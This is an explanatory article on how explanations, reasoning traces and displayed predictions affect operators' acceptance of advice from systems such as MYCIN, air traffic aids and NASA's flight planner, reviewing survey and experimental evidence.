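# Explanations and shown reasoning as grounds for accepting a system's advice

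## Basic terms for advice, operators and explanations

Advisory systems are computer programs that recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. Physicians use them to choose drugs, auditors to judge accounts, and airlines to replan flights. The person usually has to act before the outcome is known, and so tends to ask why the system recommends this action and what will follow from it. Programmers have tried to supply answers since the expert systems of the 1970s, which stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. People now ask the same questions about advice from language models. It is harder to tell whether the answers improve people's decisions or only make people more likely to agree with the system.

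Suppose an airline dispatcher is following a flight to Hamburg when thunderstorms close in on the airport. A planning program recommends diverting to Hanover. That recommendation is the advice. The dispatcher is the operator, the person who decides whether to act on the advice and answers for the result. Acting on it is acceptance, or reliance. The program may also display an explanation, such as a few lines about fuel and runway length. Verification means establishing whether a particular piece of advice is correct. The dispatcher could do this by calling Hanover to ask whether the runway is open, even if she learns nothing about how the program chose Hanover.

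### Acceptance, trust and the four outcomes

Trust is an attitude and acceptance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. A dispatcher who distrusts the planner may still follow its advice at the end of a night shift, when four other flights are in trouble. Another may trust the planner but reject its suggestion of Hanover because a colleague has just told her that the parking stands there are full.

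Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (decision support system), measured acceptance as behaviour. They gave 116 business students thirty plotted series of past data, each with a forecast and an explanation, and asked for their own final forecasts. Smaller adjustments to the forecasts provided counted as greater acceptance. The researchers reasoned that people leave a forecast alone when they believe it is accurate. That is plausible, but the same paper lists motives for taking advice that don't involve this belief. People like to share the blame if a decision goes wrong, and they are reluctant to turn down help altogether. A log of operators' actions therefore records acceptance, and their trust can only be inferred from it.

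Since advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or reject it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The dispatcher accepts | The dispatcher rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Hanover is the right choice | The flight goes where it should | Under-reliance: she rejects right advice |
| Hanover is the wrong choice | Over-reliance: she accepts wrong advice | She catches the planner's mistake |

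Lacave and Diez (2004) argue in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* that without explanations, users could not reject a wrong recommendation and would hesitate over a right one. Under-reliance can be hard to correct. Gönül and colleagues recount earlier experiments in which students kept ignoring a program's good advice even when they could see it outperforming them and were earning real money for their results.

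An acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of over-reliance or under-reliance. Suppose the planner makes a hundred recommendations and eighty are right. One dispatcher accepts exactly those eighty. Another accepts sixty of the right ones and all twenty of the wrong ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 80%, but the second has made forty mistakes. An explanation that made operators more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong, would reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the advice is right and how much harm each error does.

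Advice can be right and still turn out badly. Hanover may be the best choice given everything anyone could have known, and ten minutes later a disabled aircraft may block its runway. The uncertainty in a piece of advice can come from missing knowledge or from chance, which statisticians call epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. If the planner has no current report on Hanover's runway but the tower there does, a phone call removes the uncertainty. Nobody can say whether a storm cell will drift south in the next half hour, so the best available forecast is a probability. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since a better weather model turns a little of what looked like chance into knowledge. But the dispatcher has reason to respond differently to each, by looking up missing knowledge before she decides and by keeping fuel in reserve and a second airport available in case of chance events. She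 cannot tell which kind of uncertainty she faces from a bare "70% confident" beside the advice.

### MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW

Much of the vocabulary for kinds of explanation goes back to MYCIN, a program that a Stanford group built in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. MYCIN questioned a physician at a terminal and worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules whose conclusions concerned identity and treated the conditions in those rules as further goals. When it had no rules for a goal, it relied on the physician's answer. Under Rule 9, for example, if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*.

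The program stored this rule in the programming language LISP, which few physicians could read. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes how the program translated it into English. The programmers had composed every rule from a library of about sixty basic functions, each with a template containing blanks. To print a rule, the program filled the blanks with English phrases for the organism, the property and the value. A new rule needed no separate English description if it used only the standard functions. MYCIN also kept a record of the consultation, the "history tree", which held each goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and whether each rule had succeeded or on which condition it had failed. MYCIN answered a WHY question by moving up this tree and a HOW question by moving down it.

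In one consultation that Scott and colleagues print, MYCIN asks whether the patient's infection is hospital-acquired. The physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, and lists what it has already established about the organism, which is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. It then displays the rule it is applying, which states that, given those facts, if the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (again .8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. When the physician types WHY again, the program shows the higher-level goal, which is to identify the organism, and the rule that needs the category. The physician then types HOW. The program cites Rule 27 for the oxygen requirement. For the gram stain,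 it prints "You said so", with the number of the question the physician had answered earlier.

The program's explanation facility grew out of a debugging aid. According to the chapter *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe, the program's original author, added a RULE command that displayed the current rule in LISP. The group realized that an English version would give a physician at least a partial justification for the program's question. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added HOW, and a survey of physicians later confirmed the group's guess that doctors would want such a facility.

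WHY had a narrow meaning, however. Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that MYCIN translated it as a question about which rule needs a fact and what that rule concludes. A physician who types WHY may instead want to know why the rule is true, or why the program asks about alcoholism before steroids. MYCIN could answer neither question. The order of its questions often depended on the rules' numbers, which were lower for rules entered earlier.

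The numbers were also hard to interpret. Scott and colleagues define the .8 as the strength of belief in the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. This definition doesn't specify whether the remaining doubt comes from missing knowledge or from chance. Clancey says that in rules about causes, the figure generally combined probability with a judgement about costs and benefits, including how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing a treatment.

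### Rule trace, domain justification and strategy

MYCIN answered WHY and HOW with a rule trace, a list of the rules that the program applied in the case. The older literature also describes two other kinds of explanation, which drew attention because MYCIN lacked them.

One of MYCIN's rules forbade the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that soon after joining the project he knew what all the words in this rule meant but still "couldn't understand why the rule was correct". The drug binds into growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. This is the rule's domain justification, the knowledge of the field that makes the rule sound. MYCIN did not contain this knowledge and did not need it, since the rule gives the same result without it. Physicians often work this way too. When Clancey's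 group asked them to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not, or did so too slowly and tentatively to be plainly reporting steps they consciously took. A more detailed trace would therefore not have uncovered the missing knowledge. Someone has to add it and decide where to stop, because the drug's binding explains the discoloured teeth, and the chemistry of bonds explains the binding. Clancey thinks an explanation satisfies once it reaches something the listener already understands, such as, for most people, why black teeth are undesirable.

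Strategy is the plan by which a system orders its goals and hypotheses. In MYCIN, much of the strategy was implicit in the order of the conditions within a rule, so the program could not print it. Clancey's group wrote the strategy down separately for the successor program, NEOMYCIN. When a user asked why a recent hospital stay mattered, NEOMYCIN could reply that it was filling out the diagnostic picture with the patient's past medical history.

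*Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) illustrates all three kinds of explanation with a program that attributes an engine failure to a clogged fuel filter. The rule trace is that the user reported spluttering, and spluttering suggests a clogged filter. The strategic explanation is that the program had three engine subsystems to check and started with fuel because the symptoms pointed there. The domain justification is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. Southwick calls the rule trace a "reasoning trace", a term now used for language models, and calls domain justifications "deep" explanations.

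He also lists defects of the rule trace. Novices and experts get the same answer, and rules that exist only for bookkeeping or efficiency appear in the printout alongside the medical ones. Strategy is easy to undervalue. Suppose the planner discarded every airport with a night curfew, including Bremen, before comparing the rest. The dispatcher could study the rule that selected Hanover, and the engineering behind its runway requirement, without discovering that Bremen had been excluded.

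The philosopher Stephen Toulmin published a model of argument in 1958 that makes clearer what each kind of explanation contributes. In this model, someone makes a claim and a challenger asks what it is based on. The answer is the data. A challenger who accepts the data may still ask, in the phrase that *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) quotes, "How do you get there?" The answer to that is the warrant, a general statement that authorises the step from this sort of data to this sort of claim. Backing is the information or experience that validates the warrant. The model also includes a qualifier for the strength of the claim and a rebuttal for the circumstances in which it fails.

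In *Medical Arguments in an Automated Health Care System*, Shankar, Tu and Musen describe an explanation facility they built on this model for ATHENA, a program that advises on high blood pressure. Their example is a recommendation to add a thiazide diuretic, a common blood-pressure drug, for a patient with isolated systolic hypertension, in which only the upper of the two pressure readings is high. Their rebuttal slot covers the case where the program filled a gap in the patient's record with an assumption that does not fit the patient. This uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. The other four elements are shown below, alongside those of the diversion.

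| Element | Blood-pressure advice | Diversion | Where the operator finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Add a thiazide diuretic | Divert to Hanover | The advice itself |
| Data | The patient has isolated systolic hypertension | Storms over Hamburg, fuel for fifty minutes, Hanover open | Rule trace |
| Warrant | That condition is a compelling indication for the drug | A flight that cannot land at its destination goes to the nearest open airport with a long enough runway | Rule trace |
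| Backing | The national guideline report and the medical literature | The braking tests and fuel studies behind that policy | Domain justification |

A MYCIN rule is a warrant, and a rule trace shows the rule together with the data that satisfied its conditions. An operator can use the trace to check that the rule applies to the case. To judge whether the rule is a good one, she also needs its backing, which an experienced physician might already have from her training. The table has no row for strategy, because strategy concerns which claims the system considered and in what order, not the support for any one claim. But Clancey came to see a strategy as a kind of argument with its own content, so a designer could presumably set out data, warrant and backing for the decision to discard airports with curfews.

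### Two opposite senses of "justification"

Writers on expert systems use "justification" approvingly. *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) treats it as one type of explanation that a program can offer to auditors. In ordinary speech, the word also covers an argument someone makes to defend a decision they have already made. The difference matters to an operator because sound grounds from the field are a reason to think the advice is right, whereas a skilled advocate can defend almost any decision.

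A system's line of reasoning consists of the steps by which it reached its advice, and its line of explanation consists of the steps it presents. The two can differ. Suppose the planner chose Hanover because handling fees are low there, and separate software then wrote a paragraph about Hanover's long runway and clear skies. Every sentence in the paragraph may be true, but neither the runway nor the weather played any part in the choice. If the fees had favoured Bremen, the same software would have praised Bremen instead.

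"Justification" can mean two things, so the word is best not used alone. A "domain justification" is the knowledge of the field that makes a step or rule sound. An "after-the-fact justification" is an argument composed to support advice already reached. The second kind may consist entirely of true statements, chosen because they favour the conclusion, so truth alone does not distinguish the two.

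Something that looks like a domain justification can also be false. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Clancey reports that biological research has discredited this account, but the sign remains useful and the story still helps students remember it. In the 1970s, his group regarded a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. By 1993, he preferred to call such texts "post-hoc design rationales", which help later readers see why someone wrote a rule, and improve it, but do not prove it correct.

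A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to generate text. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps are the reasoning trace, also called chain of thought. The model generates this trace the same way it generates the answer, piece by piece, whereas MYCIN's rule trace came from the program's record of the rules it had run.

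## Why operators ask for reasons before they act

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports a survey of 146 physicians on what a program that gives clinical advice should be able to do. Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's original author, helped run the survey, and the results supported his group's guess about what doctors wanted. The physicians rated fifteen statements, which the researchers scored from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions had the highest average, 1.42. Portability and constant availability came second, at 1.14. The statement that a program should never make an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45, the second-lowest score.

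We cannot conclude from the questionnaire that physicians cared more about explanations than about accuracy. Both of its statements about accuracy contained the word "never", and none covered ordinary accuracy. A doctor who would refuse to use a program that was wrong one time in five could still disagree that it must never be wrong. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a program as good as a human expert, provided it could also explain itself and was easy to work with.

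Eighty-five of the physicians had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980 and received the questionnaire about a month beforehand. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors, of whom 88 never replied. Teach and Shortliffe concede in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, because nearly everyone in both groups was an academic or had academic ties. In their recommendations, they see no reason to expect a markedly different result from a national survey, but the caution in the footnote is safer to rely on. Still, the ranking of demands was fairly stable among respondents. Doctors in private practice were more pessimistic than academics about computers' effects on medicine, but the two groups made much the same demands. Half of the course participants filled in the questionnaire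 again afterwards, and they demanded more overall but kept the same order of importance.

This evidence concerns what people say they want. Almost half of the physicians had no experience with computers, so they were rating a feature they had probably never used. People may also want an explanation and still not open it. Gregor and Benbasat, in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed experiments with advisory programs and concluded that users will not consult explanations that take too much effort to get. They recommend displaying explanations automatically where this is unobtrusive.

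Teach and Shortliffe also advised designers to have a program justify its advice in "terms that are understandable and persuasive". An understandable explanation may fail to persuade a physician because she finds the grounds for the recommendation weak, and she may be better off rejecting it.

### Auditors' beliefs before and after an explanation

Ye and Johnson noted in 1995 that there was little evidence that explanations changed anyone's confidence in a program's conclusions. They tested this with twenty practising auditors, who all had more than six years' experience, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019). The auditors read six conclusions about a fictitious medical products company, which the experimenters had written to look like the output of an expert system. They rated how strongly they believed each conclusion, looked at an explanation, and rated their belief again.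 The explanation could be a rule trace, a domain justification or an account of the program's strategy.

Belief rose after the explanations, and domain justifications raised it most. The auditors also spent more time on rule traces and domain justifications than on strategy. Toulmin's model suggests that an experienced auditor can often see which figures a conclusion rests on, but is more likely to doubt whether those figures support it. A domain justification addresses that doubt. But the auditors could choose which type of explanation to see, so those who opened a domain justification may have been the ones whose doubts it could settle.

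The paper's title refers to "user acceptance", but the ratings measured belief. An auditor may find a conclusion more credible and still order further tests before she signs the accounts.

Ye and Johnson describe auditing as a field in which judgements are highly consequential and hard to verify, and they expected their findings to hold in other such fields. Auditing is a sensible place to study explanations, since an auditor who cannot check a conclusion must rely mostly on the explanation. But the difficulty of checking also makes the result hard to interpret, because a rise in belief looks the same whether or not the conclusion is sound. The experimenters wrote both the conclusions and the explanations, and a competent writer could presumably have written a plausible explanation for the opposite conclusion too. The experiment therefore shows that domain justifications can change experienced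 auditors' minds, but not that the auditors were right to change them.

### Four accounts of why reasons matter

Whether such a change of mind is good depends partly on why people want reasons. Researchers have proposed several answers, and more than one may be right.

Psychologists have found that people discount advice, giving it less weight than their own opinions. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger attributed this to people having less access to an adviser's reasons than to their own. The dispatcher who favours Bremen knows why she favours it, but she sees only that the planner favours Hanover, so Bremen seems better supported. On this account, an explanation corrects the imbalance by giving her the planner's reasons.

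In Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier's argumentative account of reasoning, people reason mainly to produce arguments that will convince others and to evaluate the arguments others offer them. A speaker's interests seldom match a listener's exactly, so the listener has cause to be wary of being misled. She can accept a claim because she trusts the speaker, or she can inspect the argument for it. Inspecting the argument lets her learn from someone she does not trust. A planning program has no interests of its own, but the company that built or configured it does, and the dispatcher may suspect that someone has configured it to favour airports with low handling fees.

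The remaining two accounts come from the operator's position. She may know something that the planner has missed, such as that the parking stands at Hanover are full. Seeing what the planner took into account would tell her whether it had included that. She must also answer for the decision, and "the planner recommended it" will be a poor reply to a passenger or manager who asks why the flight went to Hanover.

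The four accounts lead to different expectations about when an operator will ask for reasons and which ones will satisfy her.

| Account | The operator should want reasons most when | What should satisfy her |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to reasons | She has already formed her own view | The adviser's grounds, to compare with her own |
| Vigilance towards the source | She has little cause to trust the adviser | A strong argument, or a good record in place of one |
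| Missing information | She knows something the adviser may not | The facts the adviser used in this case |
| Answering for the decision | Someone will examine the decision later | Reasons she can repeat to that person |

These differences matter to a designer. A published accuracy record might satisfy an operator who is merely wary of the program, but it would not help one who wants to know about the parking stands, because a program that is right 95% of the time may still lack a fact that is crucial today. An after-the-fact justification could be enough for an operator who only needs something to write in the log, but it would not help anyone discover what the program had missed.

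### What the experiments on discounting support

In a typical advice experiment, people estimate a quantity, see someone else's estimate, and then give a final answer. Researchers compute the weight of advice as

weight = |final − initial| / |advice − initial|.

Suppose the dispatcher expects the storm to close Hamburg for 20 minutes and the planner estimates 40. If she settles on 25, she has moved 5 of the 20 minutes toward the planner's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.25. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets and found an average weight of 0.39. It also found signs of publication bias, which suggest the true figure is lower.

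The usual benchmark for the weight given to advice is 0.5, because averaging two imperfect estimates tends to cancel some of their errors. But 0.5 is the best weight only if both estimates are equally accurate. If the two sets of errors are independent and neither runs consistently high or low, the best weight is s² / (s² + a²), where s is the typical size of the operator's error and a is that of the adviser's. If the adviser's typical error is half the operator's, the best weight is 4/5, and a weight of 0.39 falls much further short of it than it would with an equally accurate adviser. If the adviser is much less accurate than the operator, even 0.39 is too high.

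Jack Soll and Albert Mannes tested whether people discount advice because they know their own reasons. They removed the cues on which people had based their first estimates, and the discounting did not diminish. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* adds that people also discount advice about novel situations, where they have hardly more evidence for their own view than for the adviser's.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. In their first experiment, 99 people recruited online estimated life expectancy in eight countries. They then saw each of their answers next to another participant's and could revise it. On the sixth question, the researchers secretly switched the labels, presenting an arbitrary number as the person's own earlier answer and the person's real answer as someone else's. Anyone with access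 to the reasons behind the real answer should have favoured it, whatever its label. About a quarter of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed a switch. The rest favoured the number they believed to be theirs, and the same thing happened in three further experiments.

In one experiment, the researchers put participants under time pressure, and their bias towards the answer they believed was their own did not shrink. Inventing reasons takes time, so this makes it less likely that the bias comes from people inventing reasons for whatever they take to be their own opinion, though it doesn't rule that out. The task is a more serious limitation. Few people have much of a reason for putting life expectancy in Brazil at 68 rather than 72, and these participants were earning fifty cents for about six minutes' work. A dispatcher who has just spoken to the tower at Bremen has a real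 reason, and she would surely recognise it if the planner showed it to her.

An earlier experiment by Nigel Harvey and Clare Harries, which Trouche and colleagues describe, gives the access account a little more support. People combined forecasts from four advisers, one of which was sometimes their own earlier forecast. They gave their own forecast extra weight even when the experimenters attributed it to somebody else. They also gave extra weight to a stranger's forecast labelled as theirs. So both the content and the label can affect how much weight people give a forecast when the two do not compete. In the life-expectancy experiments, where they did compete, the label had the stronger effect.

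The vigilance account fits some of this evidence better. In the meta-analysis, information about the adviser's likely quality was the strongest predictor of how much weight people gave the advice. Trouche and colleagues also cite several experiments in which people discounted advice less when they could exchange arguments with the adviser. Auditors respond to machines in a similar way. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) varied how specific a specialist's explanation was. When the explanation was vaguer, auditors had less to think through, and their judgements showed signs of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on advice because a machine produced it.

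An explanation can also increase reliance without justifying any particular piece of advice. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), whose experiments *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* summarises, had students search 200 photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier, with help from a simulated detector. After seeing the detector make mistakes, students distrusted it even when it was more reliable than they were. Those who had read why it might err, for example because the shading of a tree can resemble a person, relied on it more. This explanation was about the detector, not about whether the next photograph contained a soldier. The result therefore fits the idea that people are deciding whom to trust better than the idea that they lack the adviser's reasons for the case.

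Trust cannot be the only explanation either. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) asked 89 people across two experiments to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. Participants saw the dots for half a second, gave a direction and their confidence in it, and then saw an artificial adviser's judgement and confidence before deciding again. The seven advisers differed in quality, and the researchers deliberately gave them no intentions or interests. In the second experiment, the researchers also told participants how accurate their own judgements and the adviser's had been.

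Participants adjusted to the quality of each adviser, but they still put too much weight on their own judgement, and they lost the most by this when the adviser was good. If people discounted advice only as a precaution against dishonest or incompetent advisers, a known record of accuracy should have reduced the discounting more. Sperber and Mercier could answer that the precaution is a fixed habit, which evolved among people with conflicting interests and persists where it serves no purpose. That may be true, but it makes their account harder to refute.

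None of these estimation tasks tests whether operators ask for reasons to find out what an adviser has missed, because both sides face the same question and neither has information the other lacks. Gregor and Benbasat's review comes closer. They concluded that people want explanations when something looks anomalous, when they want to learn, or when they need a specific piece of knowledge to take part in solving a problem. An anomaly could mean that the program lacks a fact, but it could equally make a wary operator suspicious of the program, so the finding fits both accounts. An experimenter could separate them by giving operators a program with an excellent record, then telling half of them a fact that the program might lack. If that half asked for more explanations than the rest, the program's record could not be all that mattered to them.

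Physicians may also want explanations because they have to answer for their decisions. The most telling evidence is the statement they rated lowest, at −0.80, that a program should become the standard for acceptable medical practice. Under such a standard, doctors would have to defend every departure from the program's advice. The physicians also thought it fairly likely that patients would blame the program for errors in treatment. These answers show that the physicians were thinking about responsibility, but not that this was why they wanted explanations, since the survey never asked for their reasons.

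### Air traffic controllers and their own solutions

Professional air traffic controllers provide a harder test because they have real reasons for what they do. When two aircraft are on course to pass too close together, a controller can turn either of them, to either side, or change its speed. Several solutions are usually safe, and controllers have their own preferences. Researchers therefore asked whether controllers would more readily accept a machine's solution if it matched their own way of solving the problem. They call this match, in both the solution and the reasoning behind it, strategic conformance.

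Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst recorded how controllers solved a set of simulated conflicts. Later they showed the controllers the same conflicts with solutions that supposedly came from an automated aid. Some of these solutions were the controller's own, either exact replays or a kind of average of several earlier attempts. Controllers accepted these matching solutions more often than the others, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster. But they also rejected 25% of the matching solutions, which they believed came from a machine.

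This resembles the experiments on life expectancy, though here the participants were experts with a skill they used every day. The result could mean that they were biased against machines, that they had changed their minds, or that the display gave them too little help in seeing why the solution made sense. A 2015 follow-up by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, examined each possibility with fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees.

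In the first week, each controller solved the same conflict four times, with other traffic scenarios in between so that they would not recognise it. The researchers spent the second week preparing advice. In the third week, the controllers faced the conflict again and received either a solution in their own style or a different but acceptable solution from a colleague.

The researchers told the five experienced controllers in one session that the advice came from a human controller and in another that it came from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 solutions, so neither the source nor conformance could have made much difference to acceptance. Some said in a questionnaire that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. Afterwards the controllers rated the "human" solutions as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels. The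 researchers detected no similar bias in which solutions the controllers accepted, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

The trainees compared two displays. One showed which headings were open to an aircraft at its current speed. The other showed the options at every speed at once and made it easier to see which other aircraft were in the way. Trainees said the fuller display made the rationale for a solution much easier to understand, but they did not accept more advice with it. Across both displays, they accepted 78% of the solutions in their own style and 67% of the others. There were eighteen of each, so the difference was two solutions and could easily be due to chance.

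The display result is a reason not to treat a feeling of understanding as a measure of anything else. It is weaker evidence about explanations themselves, because the fuller display showed the constraints on an aircraft's movement but not why the aid had chosen one solution over another. For example, a trainee could see that a right turn was safe without learning why the aid preferred it to a left turn.

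Westin and colleagues found that the controllers' own inconsistency could plausibly explain the earlier rejections. Seven of the fourteen always steered the aircraft they were controlling behind the other one, and four always steered it in front. Three did each twice, so a replay of their own earlier solution could easily look wrong to them. "The same solution" could also reasonably be defined in more than one way. A controller who always sent aircraft A behind aircraft B might do so by turning A one time and B the next. Some of the supposedly matching advice may therefore have matched the wrong feature of the controller's style.

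The researchers also told these controllers that every piece of advice would resolve the conflict, though not always in the best way. Because safety was guaranteed, the controllers risked little by accepting a solution they disliked or rejecting a good one. In a real control room, a controller would want reasons largely because the advice might be unsafe.

Westin and colleagues suggest introducing new aids with high conformance and reducing it as controllers come to trust them. This is attractive because controllers may not use an aid until they trust it, and they need to use it to learn to trust it. But when an aid recommends what the controller would have done anyway, it adds least to the quality of her decision and at most saves her some time. Agreement is also weak evidence that either of them is right, and the researchers acknowledge that an aid modelled on controllers will sometimes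 reproduce their errors. Once conformance is reduced, the controller would have to extend the trust she built while the aid was copying her to a different kind of advice, which she has had no chance to test.

### Acceptance and the quality of decisions

The auditors' stronger beliefs and the controllers' higher acceptance rates don't show whether anyone made better decisions. Westin and colleagues note that a well-designed explanation can build trust and, as a side effect, hide a machine's errors. To test whether an explanation helps, an experimenter needs a task with a known right answer and a comparison group that works without the explanation.

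Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent used such a task in 1987. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* reports that university students had to work out which of several factories was polluting a river, while a computer recommended which pollutants to test for. Students who could ask the computer why it made a recommendation did better than those who could not. This result would hold whichever of the four motives the students had for wanting reasons, because the experimenters knew which factory was responsible. Teach and Shortliffe had no such answer to check against, because the physicians they surveyed were rating imaginary programs with no patient in front of them.

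## Choosing which reasons, predictions and uncertainties to show

A planning program may compare dozens of runways on weather, length, crosswind and distance before it recommends Hanover. A dispatcher with five flights in trouble has time to read only a few lines about the recommendation, so the designer has to decide in advance which lines to show.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts the information that a display gives about a system into three levels. Chen and colleagues wrote it for the US Army Research Laboratory, with soldiers and robots in mind. They adapted the levels from a theory by Mica Endsley, who divided awareness of a changing situation into perceiving its elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Level 1 covers what the system proposes, along with its current state and goals.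 Level 2 covers why it proposes this, including the constraints and trade-offs it considered. Level 3 covers what it predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are.

For the diversion, with invented figures, the three levels might look like this.

| Level | Question | Information about the Hamburg flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What does the planner propose? | Divert to Hanover now. |
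| 2 | Why? | Storms cover Hamburg. The flight has fuel for 50 minutes. Hanover is the nearest open airport with a long enough runway. Bremen has a night curfew. |
| 3 | What will happen, and how certain is it? | The flight lands in 20 minutes with fuel for another 30. It has an 85% chance of landing at the first attempt, and a second attempt would take 10 minutes. The report on the runway's braking is two hours old. A storm cell may drift south. |

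MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW all belong at level 2. They covered rules and facts, but not what would happen to the patient. Domain justifications and accounts of strategy also belong at level 2, so a designer who decides to show that level still has most of the choices to make. The levels also overlap. Chen and colleagues list a system's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. This does little harm if the designer uses the levels as a checklist.

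Level 3 needs the most careful wording. The dispatcher can't use "85%" until she knows what counts as success and what happens otherwise. Here, in the other 15% of cases, the plane has to fly around for a second attempt, which is tolerable with 30 minutes of fuel but alarming with 12. The display should also list the old braking report and the storm cell separately from the 85%, because a call to the tower could resolve the uncertainty about braking but not about the storm.

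Chen and colleagues warn against expecting trust to rise with transparency. They want people to use a system when it is accurate and override it when it isn't. Learning that the planner has no recent braking report should make the dispatcher trust this recommendation less.

### Leaving out the reasons when time is short

Under the model, a display need not show all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that in a time-sensitive situation an operator may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome (levels 1 and 3). Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, add that reasons could do harm if absorbing them delayed the decision too long.

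The case for showing predictions instead of reasons is that reasons often matter only through their consequences. A long runway counts in Hanover's favour because the aircraft can stop on it. If the predicted chance of a safe landing already reflects the runway's length, listing the length as well gives the dispatcher the same consideration twice. She can compare "lands with 30 minutes of fuel" with the minimum she will accept, without knowing how the planner calculated the 30 minutes.

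This only works if the prediction accounts for everything that matters to her. She can't tell from the 85% whether the planner accounted for the full parking stands at Hanover. A list of reasons might show this, but only if she noticed that parking was missing, which is hard in a hurry. A designer who knows the planner's inputs could instead add a short note that the planner has not checked parking. She could read that faster than the reasons and learn more from it.

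There is little evidence that showing reasons slows people down. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies that added information to a display in steps. Three measured how long people took. Two of those found no difference, and the third found that people spent longer at each decision point in one of its two experiments. Bhaskara also noted that nobody had tested whether levels 1 and 3 are enough under time pressure. A NASA experiment outside the review comes close to testing this.

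### Twelve pilots and NASA's flight planner

NASA built the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner for "super dispatchers" who would help reduced flight crews from the ground, a job that does not yet exist. The planner examines runways within 200 nautical miles of an aircraft. It estimates the risk of each from factors such as weather on the way, crosswind, braking, terrain and the number of people living under the approach path, and recommends a diversion.

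Sadler and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots, all but one with more than 10,000 hours of flying experience, to play the super dispatcher. Each pilot worked through six scenarios set around Colorado and had to land six aircraft in each, under time pressure. Each made 36 decisions, 12 with each of three displays. The first display gave only the recommended airport and runway and basic facts such as runway length and distance. The second added the probability of landing at the first attempt. The third also gave reasons, written as statements about the route, the approach and the landing. With every display, pilots could open the weather broadcasts and charts the planner had relied on.

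Each scenario had three low-risk aircraft, whose best option had a success probability between 0.8 and 1.0, and three high-risk aircraft, whose best option had a success probability between 0.4 and 0.65.

The pilots rated their trust on a seven-item questionnaire, and it was highest when the recommendation came with reasons and lowest when it came alone (F(2, 22) = 4.39, p < 0.05). *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design*, a companion paper by Lyons, Sadler and colleagues on the same experiment, reports 13 pilots, but the 22 error degrees of freedom in that statistic fit 12.

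Pilots checked the recommended airport less often when the display was more informative. They opened its weather or charts 62–65% of the time with the bare recommendation and 28–44% of the time with the two fuller displays, and the difference between displays was significant (p = 0.015). The researchers separately recorded whether pilots explored alternatives, which meant asking for the planner's evaluation of any other airport or for its weather.

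| | Recommendation only | With probability | With probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored alternatives, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| Explored alternatives, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Pilots who accepted every recommendation, low-risk aircraft | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Pilots who accepted every recommendation, high-risk aircraft | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

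Showing the probability alone accounts for nearly all of the change in what pilots looked up. Adding reasons to it made no significant difference to how often they checked or explored. Since the second display gives levels 1 and 3 without level 2, this offers some support for leaving out the reasons when time is short. The probability also helped pilots decide where to focus their effort. When they saw only the recommendation, they explored equally often for low-risk and high-risk aircraft because they couldn't tell which were which.

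Sadler and colleagues claim in their abstract that agreement with the planner increased with transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant (p > 0.10). Agreement ranged from 73% to 95%, which left little room for an increase. Risk did have a significant effect on agreement (p = 0.046). The paper describes the direction of this effect inconsistently, but its figures show that pilots agreed more often for low-risk aircraft (79–95%) than for high-risk ones (73–86%).

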